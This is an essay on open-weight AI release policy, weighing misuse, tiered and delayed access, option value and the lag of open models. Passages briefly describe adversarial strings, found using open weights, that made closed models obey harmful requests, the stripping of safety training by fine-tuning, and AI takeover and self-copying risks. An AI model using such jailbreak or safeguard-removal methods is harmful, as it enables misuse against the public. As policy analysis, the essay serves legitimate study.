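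### From a 2023 warning to Anthropic's position

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues applied the argument to AI early and in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They granted that open-source software had done a great deal of good, and that the models of the time arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some near-future models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

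They gave several reasons why the comparison with ordinary software fails. When programmers find a flaw in open-source software, they can usually fix it, and most users will install the fix. Flaws in AI models are harder to correct, and someone who wants to exploit a flaw has no reason to install a fix. Users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Releasing one model's weights can also help people attack other companies' closed models. Researchers had used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

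Seger and her co-authors wanted developers to consider how others might modify a model before deciding whether to release it, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough. They expected some models to become safe to release as society grew more resilient, so they did not want every model closed permanently. The argument for waiting is therefore about option value, since a developer that withholds a model can still release it later.

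Their own figures suggest that the option to restrict doesn't last. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000. Models also leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. Keeping a model closed therefore gives people limited time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use that time.

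Dario Amodei set out a narrower position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He rejected a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will overtake the United States in AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret for its army and security ministry.

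The danger he ranked second was that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, since developers have little control over them after release. But he said banning American companies from using open-weight models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

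Amodei asked for three measures:

- stopping the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the smuggling that gets round existing controls
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed

He wanted less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, to be exempt. He also said testing would have to be global to be effective. He thought China might agree, since it has its own interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

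Even if open and closed models face the same tests, an open-weight model should have to pass by a larger margin. If a closed model barely passes and then turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict it, but nobody can restrict a model once its weights are public. Tests protect the public only if somebody can stop the release of a model that fails, so one can oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still support banning the release of particular ones.

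Axios reported that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal. A crackdown on distillation would also protect them. The statement is one-sided about lock-in, too. Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will entrench their power, but none of his three measures would do much to stop an American company or president from using a lead in AI to do the same.

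### Whether the remedy would itself cause lock-in

The main objection to the case for restriction is that Bostrom's remedies could produce the lock-in that supporters of open weights fear. The policing he describes would have to stop individuals and small groups, almost without fail, from doing things that nearly everybody condemns. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies their activity, and officers in monitoring stations review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

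For the worst biological threats, every country would need something equally reliable, and other states would have grounds to complain if one refused because it valued privacy or personal freedom. Under the hypothesis, global governance could come from one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency, and it would not have to be democratic. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, governments might have to build the surveillance in advance and keep it on standby.

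Whoever controlled the tags and monitoring stations could find opponents before they organise. People could not plan a strike or leak a document in private, and might have no other country to flee to. The system's founders might have good intentions, but their successors would inherit it and might not. Software would do most of the watching, so rulers would need fewer officials who might refuse an order. Supporters of open weights can therefore argue that their critics want to preserve the option to restrict AI by means that could leave society with no other political options.

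Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that it could be "game over for political progress" if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government. He describes surveillance on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. Futurism's *Big Brother* quotes him telling a TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason in favour of them, whose strength is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the others.

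Bostrom also offers some replies. Engineers could design the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent bodies, and so that each official sees only what they need. A careful project begun in calm times might forestall a much worse one begun in panic after an attack. Some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the alternative were mass death. The proposal for independent bodies is the least reassuring, because a ruler seizing power would begin by taking control of them. Bostrom treats the design's chance of succeeding in practice as a separate question. He recommends starting with narrower steps, such as vetting laboratory staff and tracking dangerous materials, which carry much less risk of lock-in.

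Other writers doubt that the remedy would make the world safer. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous technologies have technological antidotes, and that free, rapid research finds them sooner. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for instance, could counter bioterrorism. If a world government misjudged which research to stop, the mistake could last a long time because nobody else would be free to correct it. A commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom never presented surveillance as a cure for everything and had discussed its dangers. The argument also depends on antidotes arriving in time, and Amodei worries that a biological attacker could act quickly while a defence took years.

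The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions the premise. He has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and he warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. The lack of a demonstrated trend is a fair reason to ask for evidence before giving up liberties, but it is less reassuring about a new technology, since the first catastrophic technology need not follow any trend.

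Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, points out that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises some of its victims. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance stopped nine plots in ten but oppression made plotters ten times as common, the world would be no safer. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Ćirković proposes instead that possible technologies be mapped in advance, so that governments know which few to restrict and don't have to watch everybody.

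The objection applies less directly to open weights than to Bostrom's panopticon. Critics of release can even use it to support their own case. Once a dangerous model is public, one of the few remedies left is to watch the people who might use it, so restricting a few developers now may avoid the need to watch everyone later. Supporters can answer that the restriction has to cover every capable developer in the world, since one release is enough, and that no existing body has that authority. Both points are right, and their relative weight depends on how many capable developers there are. Inspecting the few companies that can train a frontier model is ordinary regulation. But as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, many more organisations will be able to reach it, and a government that still wanted to prevent the release of models with that capability would have to inspect all of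 those organisations.

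## Positions between full release and full closure

Many of the people quoted so far want something between publishing every model and publishing none. The proposals in between differ over which choice to protect and who would get to make it.

### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tying a model's openness to how safe its developer can show it to be. Most current models could stay open. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

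*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of what happens without common thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Meanwhile, anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, and no shared test for it existed.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Models for learning would be open. Models for research and business would require more registration and record-keeping as they became more capable. Frontier models would never be downloadable, and only vetted organisations could use them, with every use logged. An assessor would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a modest tutoring model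 that could also act unsupervised for long periods might end up in the top tier.

Tiered release is meant to preserve society's option to restrict the strongest models and ordinary users' option to own weaker ones. It can fail because tests cover only the model as released, and users can modify it afterward. Researchers have stripped the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200, so Toh and Jain want assessors to check whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Models offered only to vetted users can also leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. People who fear concentrated power would consider that a failure even if every test worked.

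### A head start for defenders

Delayed release is meant to give everyone the weights after defenders have had time to prepare. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a developer giving vetted security researchers early access to an AI agent that finds flaws in open-source software. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines commits to staging its releases and supporting defenders.

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal or distil a closed model, while a small hospital can't, so withholding it may delay the hospital more than the intelligence service.

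A head start works only if defenders finish their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. Commey gives the chance of success as μ/(μ+λ) × (1−e^(−(μ+λ)τ)). If defenders need about five months on average and attackers need just over a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer window would barely help.

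Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions and aren't probabilities. Permanent control's share rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it. The comparison is stronger evidence that no policy is best under all assumptions than that any particular policy is right.

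Defenders may be too slow to make good use of a head start. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, frontier AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Some defenders may also not get the head start at all. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology industry, complains that the security of open-source software now depends on subscriptions, memberships and verification schemes. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could still be waiting for access when the attacks begin.

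The delay might also never end, because "when defences have caught up" sets no deadline. A company can always cite another gap in the defences to protect its subscription revenue, or declare them ready too soon because it wants to publish. Commey therefore recommends concrete milestones, such as tested patches. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which treats the timing of a release as a game between a lab, attackers and defenders, observes that existing safety frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when.

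### Deep access that the developer can revoke

A developer can also let people use a model without giving them a copy. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The developer sets rules for who may use the model and for what, and has to stop users from copying or modifying it, which would let them get round the rules.

Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for keeping it closed. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could find replacement code online and get the chatbot working.

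Shevlane wanted outsiders to have much more access than a chat window provides. For example, a researcher studying a model's internal calculations could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the weights and return the results. Outsiders would get some of the benefits of open weights, and the developer could still end their access.

A developer that can block terrorists from using its model can block critics too. Legitimate users can also run into refusals, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own machines for such emergencies, whether or not the public can download it. That would protect the operators from refusals, but it wouldn't help anyone who wasn't approved to have the model.

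### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, starts from the problem that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time and so harder to restrict. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She says a government can still monitor the most advanced AI by tracking the few organisations with enough compute to build it.

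Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to strengthen power companies' computer systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer but opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures that reduce harm from AI by when they take effect. If the threat is an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, better detection and international prosecution could deter attackers. AI tools that find and patch flaws could make an attack less likely to succeed. Backup generators in hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid could limit the damage if an attack succeeded. All of these would help whichever model the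 attackers had used, which is useful when there are many developers. The paper cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

This approach tries to make it possible for the public to live with a dangerous capability once it is widespread. It could also make it safe to publish models that would be too risky to publish today. It fails if preparation takes longer than the buffer lasts, and societies can take decades to act, as they did against smoking after its harms were widely understood. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favour preparation over restriction but admit that it needs laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the American federal government isn't good at. Toner doesn't think an adaptation strategy would necessarily work against AI systems that escape human control. Vaccines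 and generators also wouldn't restrain a president who wanted to use AI to rule. They would help against lock-in only indirectly, by weakening the case for giving somebody control over who gets AI.

### Expected deaths and safety research

A model might become dangerous before anyone has finished preparing for it. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

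Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic. Covid killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies an increase nearer 0.3 points or some chance of much worse outbreaks. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large.

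Greenblatt still thought release would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about later systems. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. He expected open weights to help safety research outside the companies. They also show the public what AI can do, which he thought would help against other dangers, including a coup by people using AI.

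On these figures, a year of open release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the later toll of 1.6 billion (20 per cent of eight billion people) by one part in 16,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt also acknowledged that open weights help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thought was probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his judgement about safety research.

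He didn't campaign for release, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thought that people mainly worried about a takeover shouldn't campaign against release either. He wanted companies to keep their safety promises, and he wanted those publishing such models to remove virology from the training data. He expected release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or survive and copy themselves on their own. He said the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access, so good structured access would weaken his case for release.

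One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-size models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing only small models would keep most of the research benefit at less risk. Someone replied that they expected researchers to move to bigger models as their tools improved, but agreed this was uncertain.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators should consider their confidence in a risk estimate as well as the size of the risk, and it would not accept estimates like Greenblatt's as grounds for restriction. Regulators should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and no measure with fewer downsides would reduce it. The paper warns that the alternative is "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies have to rent essential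 tools from a handful of companies. Where necessary, it would have regulators require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision.

Requiring good evidence protects people from restrictions based on every danger somebody can imagine. But AI Frontiers doesn't hold its own forecast of digital feudalism to that standard. For some harms, good evidence may also come too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests pressing for action in advance only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. It includes a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, but not criminal hacking with open models. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the first warning could be the pandemic itself.

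### Who decides

Someone has to set the tiers, end the delay or approve the users, and whoever does controls what everyone else may have. At present that is usually the developer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the decision to publish weights rests solely on developers' judgement. Closed developers also largely decide for themselves. For example, under an Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the chief executive and one other officer make the final deployment decision and inform the board and a trust before going ahead.

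Finding someone neutral would be hard. Companies on both sides have money at stake, and Artzi (2026) notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that academics, himself included, rely on open models for their research. Commey adds that private interests can favor either restriction or release. A lab that depends on subscription revenue may restrict too much, while one that wants to undercut a rival may publish too much.

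Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that a central repository could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use them. He also doubts that handing out copies disperses power, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it. He compares this to handcuffs, which anyone can own without gaining the power to arrest people. He is right that owning a copy isn't the same as having a vote. But if a ruler has abolished voting and now writes the rules, the freedom to use a model may be worth more than a say in those rules, because the ruler can't revoke it.

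*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually authorise high-risk models on the basis of independent tests. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies that publish their criteria, including an international one modelled on the group that sets technical standards for the internet. They admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability, and hope that a broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers will limit the harm. But their top tier includes defence uses, so a government could help control access while being one of the few customers that has it.

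Greenblatt thought that publishing a model this dangerous would be an aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed and representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. The assembly's members would have no company to protect and would give up the role afterwards, but they would still depend on experts someone else had chosen and on a government to enforce their decision. AI Frontiers proposes evaluations without a veto, which avoids most of this problem but leaves the evaluators unable to stop a dangerous release.

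These replies are more convincing as answers to the concern about favouritism than to the concern that a ruler could capture the deciding body. How much such a ruler could take away depends on the scheme.

| Scheme | What a hostile decider could do | What people would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Put every new model in the closed tier | Weights they had already downloaded |
| Delayed release | Postpone every future release | Earlier models |
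| Structured access | Cut off any user immediately | Results they had already obtained |
| Preparing society | Neglect the defences or misuse their surveillance | Models already public and defences under local control |

The default outcome when an official doesn't act matters too. If a model stays closed until an official approves it, the official can block it by doing nothing. If it becomes public on a set date unless the official objects and gives reasons, blocking it requires a visible act that a court or newspaper can challenge. A corrupt regulator would be easier to expose under the second rule, but a dangerous model would become public whenever a careful regulator ran out of time.

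## Comparing two irreversible losses

Approving the release of a model's weights too early can leave a dangerous model public permanently, but never approving it can give a company or government time to make itself impossible to challenge. In the 1970s, economists studying forests developed a method for valuing waiting, which can be extended to cases where waiting might also lead to a permanent loss.

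### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that a society could either preserve or develop, using the example of a redwood forest that nobody could restore after felling. It shows that the usual comparison of expected benefits is biased towards felling because it leaves out the value of waiting for better information. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) makes a similar argument using a plan to build a ring road round Paris through public forests.

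Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as how much more postponing a decision is worth to someone who will learn the facts before choosing than to someone who won't.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example. A forest kept permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genes, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it for farming is worth 140. Suppose, to complete the example, that both outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Keeping it permanently is worth 190 on average, so someone who had to choose today would clear it. But someone who waits to learn what the forest contains can keep it if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, which is worth 230 on average. The quasi-option value is 40, the difference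 between 230 and 190. That is more than the 10 by which clearing immediately exceeds keeping permanently, so it is better to wait.

Arrow and Fisher counted the options that an irreversible act removes as a loss to be weighed against its benefits, as *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out. The benefits are sometimes larger, so Arrow and Fisher did not conclude that irreversible acts are always wrong.

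### When waiting also does permanent damage

The forest owner can wait safely because the trees will still be there next year. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues that in many decisions every option, including waiting, can carry a risk of irreversible loss. Cutting fossil fuel use may prevent irreversible warming, but it may also lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks too. Sunstein (2003) rejected the strongest form of the precautionary principle for the same reason, since a principle that forbids every step that creates a risk also forbids doing nothing.

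*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how easily the better choice can change when both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses. In its example, a government can spend $2 billion now to stop a pollutant, or wait ten years to find out how harmful it is. The government can't get the money back, and the pollution lingers. Waiting was better by $87 million if 2% of the pollutant disappeared each year, but acting immediately was better by $162 million if only 1% did. Knowing that a decision involves uncertainty and irreversibility therefore isn't enough to decide whether to wait.

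### A two-period model

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model and can publish the weights now or wait for one period. Publishing now gives society a benefit b in the first period. With probability q, the model then proves dangerous. If the weights are already public, society loses D and receives no benefit in the second period. If the model proves safe, society receives b again. A developer that has waited publishes the model in the second period only if it is safe.

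The risk of waiting is that, with probability e, someone who controls a closed frontier model uses the first period to entrench themselves. Society then loses K, and no release follows. Publishing now lowers the probability of entrenchment by a fraction h, from e to (1−h)e, where h ranges from 0 (publishing makes no difference) to 1 (publishing prevents entrenchment completely).

The expected value of publishing now is b + (1−q)b − qD − (1−h)eK. The expected value of waiting is (1−e)(1−q)b − eK. Subtracting the second from the first shows that release beats waiting when

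b + e(1−q)b + heK > qD

The first term is the benefit society gives up by waiting. The second is the later benefit of a safe model that an entrenched holder would never release. The third is the entrenchment that release would prevent, and qD is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model.

Suppose b is 1, q is 10%, and D and K are both 50. The expected harm from release is then 5, and release is better if e is greater than 4/(0.9 + 50h). This threshold is about 8% if release would certainly prevent entrenchment (h = 1), about 15% if it would halve the risk (h = 0.5), and about 68% if it would reduce the risk by a tenth (h = 0.1). If h is below about 6%, waiting is better even if entrenchment is certain.

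These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of them. Setting D equal to K is also a moral judgement, since it puts deaths in a pandemic and the loss of self-government on the same scale. Sunstein doubts that people value such different things on a single scale. He argues, for example, that losing a species is different in kind from losing money.

Even so, the formula shows where two people disagree. Someone may be terrified of AI-enabled dictatorship and still prefer to wait, because they think published weights would do little to stop it. The value of h depends on how close open models are to the frontier and what else people need to resist, while D depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access.

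In this example, quasi-option value does not affect whether to publish now if there is no risk of entrenchment. Publishing now has an expected value of −3.1, never publishing is worth 0, and waiting to learn is worth 0.9, so even a developer that expected to learn nothing would keep the model closed. Learning matters more for a less dangerous model. If q is 3%, publishing now is worth 0.47, so a developer choosing between now and never would publish, but waiting to learn is worth 0.97. Without a risk of entrenchment, the chance to learn changes the decision from publishing to waiting only when q is between 2% and about 4%.

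### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the probability of entrenchment above which release is better, using the same invented numbers except where stated.

| Assumption | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 15% | 68% |
| Waiting teaches nothing, or the holder would never publish | 6% | 12% | 62% |
| There is a 50% chance that a rival publishes an equal model one period later | 3% | 6% | 28% |
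| Society can repair half the harm from release (D = 25) | 3% | 6% | 25% |
| Society can undo half the harm from entrenchment (K = 25) | 15% | 30% | Waiting is always better |

People often defend a release by saying that someone else would have published a similar model anyway. The unilateralist's curse implies that this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If a rival publishes an equally capable model at the same time, society gets both the harm and the protection whatever the first developer does. That possibility therefore lowers the stakes of the decision without changing which choice is better.

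A later release by a rival does change the answer. In the table's third row, the rival is beyond an entrenched holder's reach and publishes whether or not the model is dangerous, so waiting often only postpones the harm. If the chance of the rival's release rose above 80%, publishing now would be better even with no risk of entrenchment. This assumes that nobody uses the delay to prepare. If defenders could halve the harm during the delay, the thresholds in that row would rise to about 5%, 11% and 50%.

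*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes waiting in a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence. More time for safety research improves the expected result, but each state has to compare the payoff from deploying first with that from deploying second. Unlike a forest owner whose trees nobody else can fell, neither state fully controls its option to wait, because the other can deploy first.

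#### A holder that would never publish

Closed developers often say they can always publish later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, cites a stricter test of what counts as an option. The holder must have a credible right to act later and face a meaningful decision about whether to use it. A developer whose revenue depends on keeping its model closed may have a credible right to publish later without facing a meaningful decision about whether to do so.

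If the developer would keep even a safe model closed, the thresholds in the table fall only slightly, because the expected harm still dominates. The difference is greater for a less dangerous model. With q at 3% and no risk of entrenchment, waiting is worth 0.97 if the developer would publish a safe model and nothing if it wouldn't. Publishing now is worth 0.47, so waiting is better only if the developer would later publish a safe model. A binding commitment to publish on a set date, unless the model fails specific tests, would therefore justify waiting better than a general statement of openness.

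#### Learning that requires release

The arithmetic is the same if the developer is willing to publish but would learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can gather without developing a site from information that only development produces. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting down the forest, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil there. The case for some development is stronger if only development produces the information.

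Economists disagree about whether society learns more about AI's dangers by using it more widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about them as time passes, however many industries use AI. It concludes that adoption should start slowly and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms show up only through use, and finds that this usually favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

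Open weights fall somewhere between the two. A developer can learn a lot about a closed model from tests and paying customers. Full release would reveal more, but the developer could use those lessons only to decide whether to publish the next model.

#### Releasing a smaller model first

If people learn about a technology partly by using it, it may be best to start small. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1, has a one-in-three chance of causing harm of 3, and can't be withdrawn. The benefit and the expected harm cancel out, so without learning there is no reason to adopt it. In Gans's model, the best first step is to adopt it at half scale. A bigger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but it also leaves society with more of the technology if the harm is real.

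*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It proposes a cap on how far a firm can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It proves that this gives society the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much the firm cares about harm to others. But the regulator must be able to enforce the cap, and nobody can cap the number of copies of a published model. The closest equivalent is to publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

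Whether that helps depends on what the smaller model leaves out. Suppose it provides half the benefit and half the protection against entrenchment, but a tenth of the danger. With the original numbers and h = 1, publishing it first is better than waiting at any risk of entrenchment above zero, and better than full release until that risk reaches about 16%. If the danger were also only halved, a smaller release would hardly change the comparison with waiting. A developer should therefore look for smaller models that lose much more of their dangerous capabilities than of their useful ones.

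#### Losses that society can partly undo

Few harms are completely reversible or completely irreversible. Sunstein describes a continuum based on how much it would cost to restore what was lost. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack by restoring its files and fixing the flaw, but it can't bring back a patient who died while its computers were down. Voters may be able to remove a government that abused its control of AI, unless it has taken control of the elections.

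In the model, if society can repair half the harm from release, the threshold at h = 0.1 falls from 68% to 25%. If it can undo half the harm from entrenchment, waiting is better at that h however likely entrenchment is. Supporters of release therefore need to show that the entrenchment they fear would last. Critics need to show more than that a published model can't be recalled, because the harm its copies can do may shrink even if the copies last forever.

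### Whose options count

The two-period model assumes a single decision-maker who counts everybody's gains and losses, which real decision-makers don't do. A developer that receives the full benefit of release but bears only a tenth of the harm would expect to gain 1 and lose 0.5 in the first period, so it would publish even if there were no risk of entrenchment. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for firms like this, which take an outsized share of the gains or don't fully count the harm to others. A company or ruler hoping to become entrenched would make the opposite mistake, counting K as a gain and keeping the model closed.

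Waiting to release a model's weights preserves options for the developer and the regulator, not for users. The benefit to users of a regulator's option depends on whether the regulator would use it on their behalf.

The trade-off also differs between states. The American government can put pressure on developers in its territory, so closed models leave it with some control. A country with no frontier developer can't restrict those models or count on access to them. Releasing the weights gives that country an option it didn't have. It also exposes the country to attackers who use the same weights, and the country's defences may be weaker than those of the United States.

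Future people have no part in the decision, although they might live with its results for longest. Counting them adds weight to both permanent losses, but more to the longer-lasting one, so it favours whichever choice avoids that loss. Suppose defenders could deal with a dangerous model within a few years, but an entrenched ruler's successors would stay in power for generations. If that made K ten times as large, the threshold at h = 0.1 would fall from 68% to 8%. If the released model might instead cause a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovered, D, rather than K, could be ten times as large. The threshold would then rise from 8% to 96% even if release were certain to prevent entrenchment.

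## How far open models trail closed ones, and why the delay matters

Open-weight models reach a given level of capability some time after closed models do. This lag partly determines how well published weights prevent entrenchment and how much harm a dangerous model does. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests.

The table lists the main comparisons of open and closed models. Epoch AI and Raschka compare general ability, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and later published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,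 as did Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
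| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

### How researchers measure the lag

Most researchers measure the lag by starting from an open model and looking back for when a closed model first matched it. Raschka took the day each open model's weights became public and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before the release. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, when it drops. Nobody had done so by 3 December, so the lag had reached 93 days.

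At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek's R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175, with no clear trend. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated a falling lag on a similar index to zero. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

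Past lags also don't show how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, and no open model has matched that score yet.

CAISI puts different tests on one scale using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1+e^−(θᵢ−δⱼ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then converts them to points so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. American models had been at V4 Pro's level about eight months earlier.

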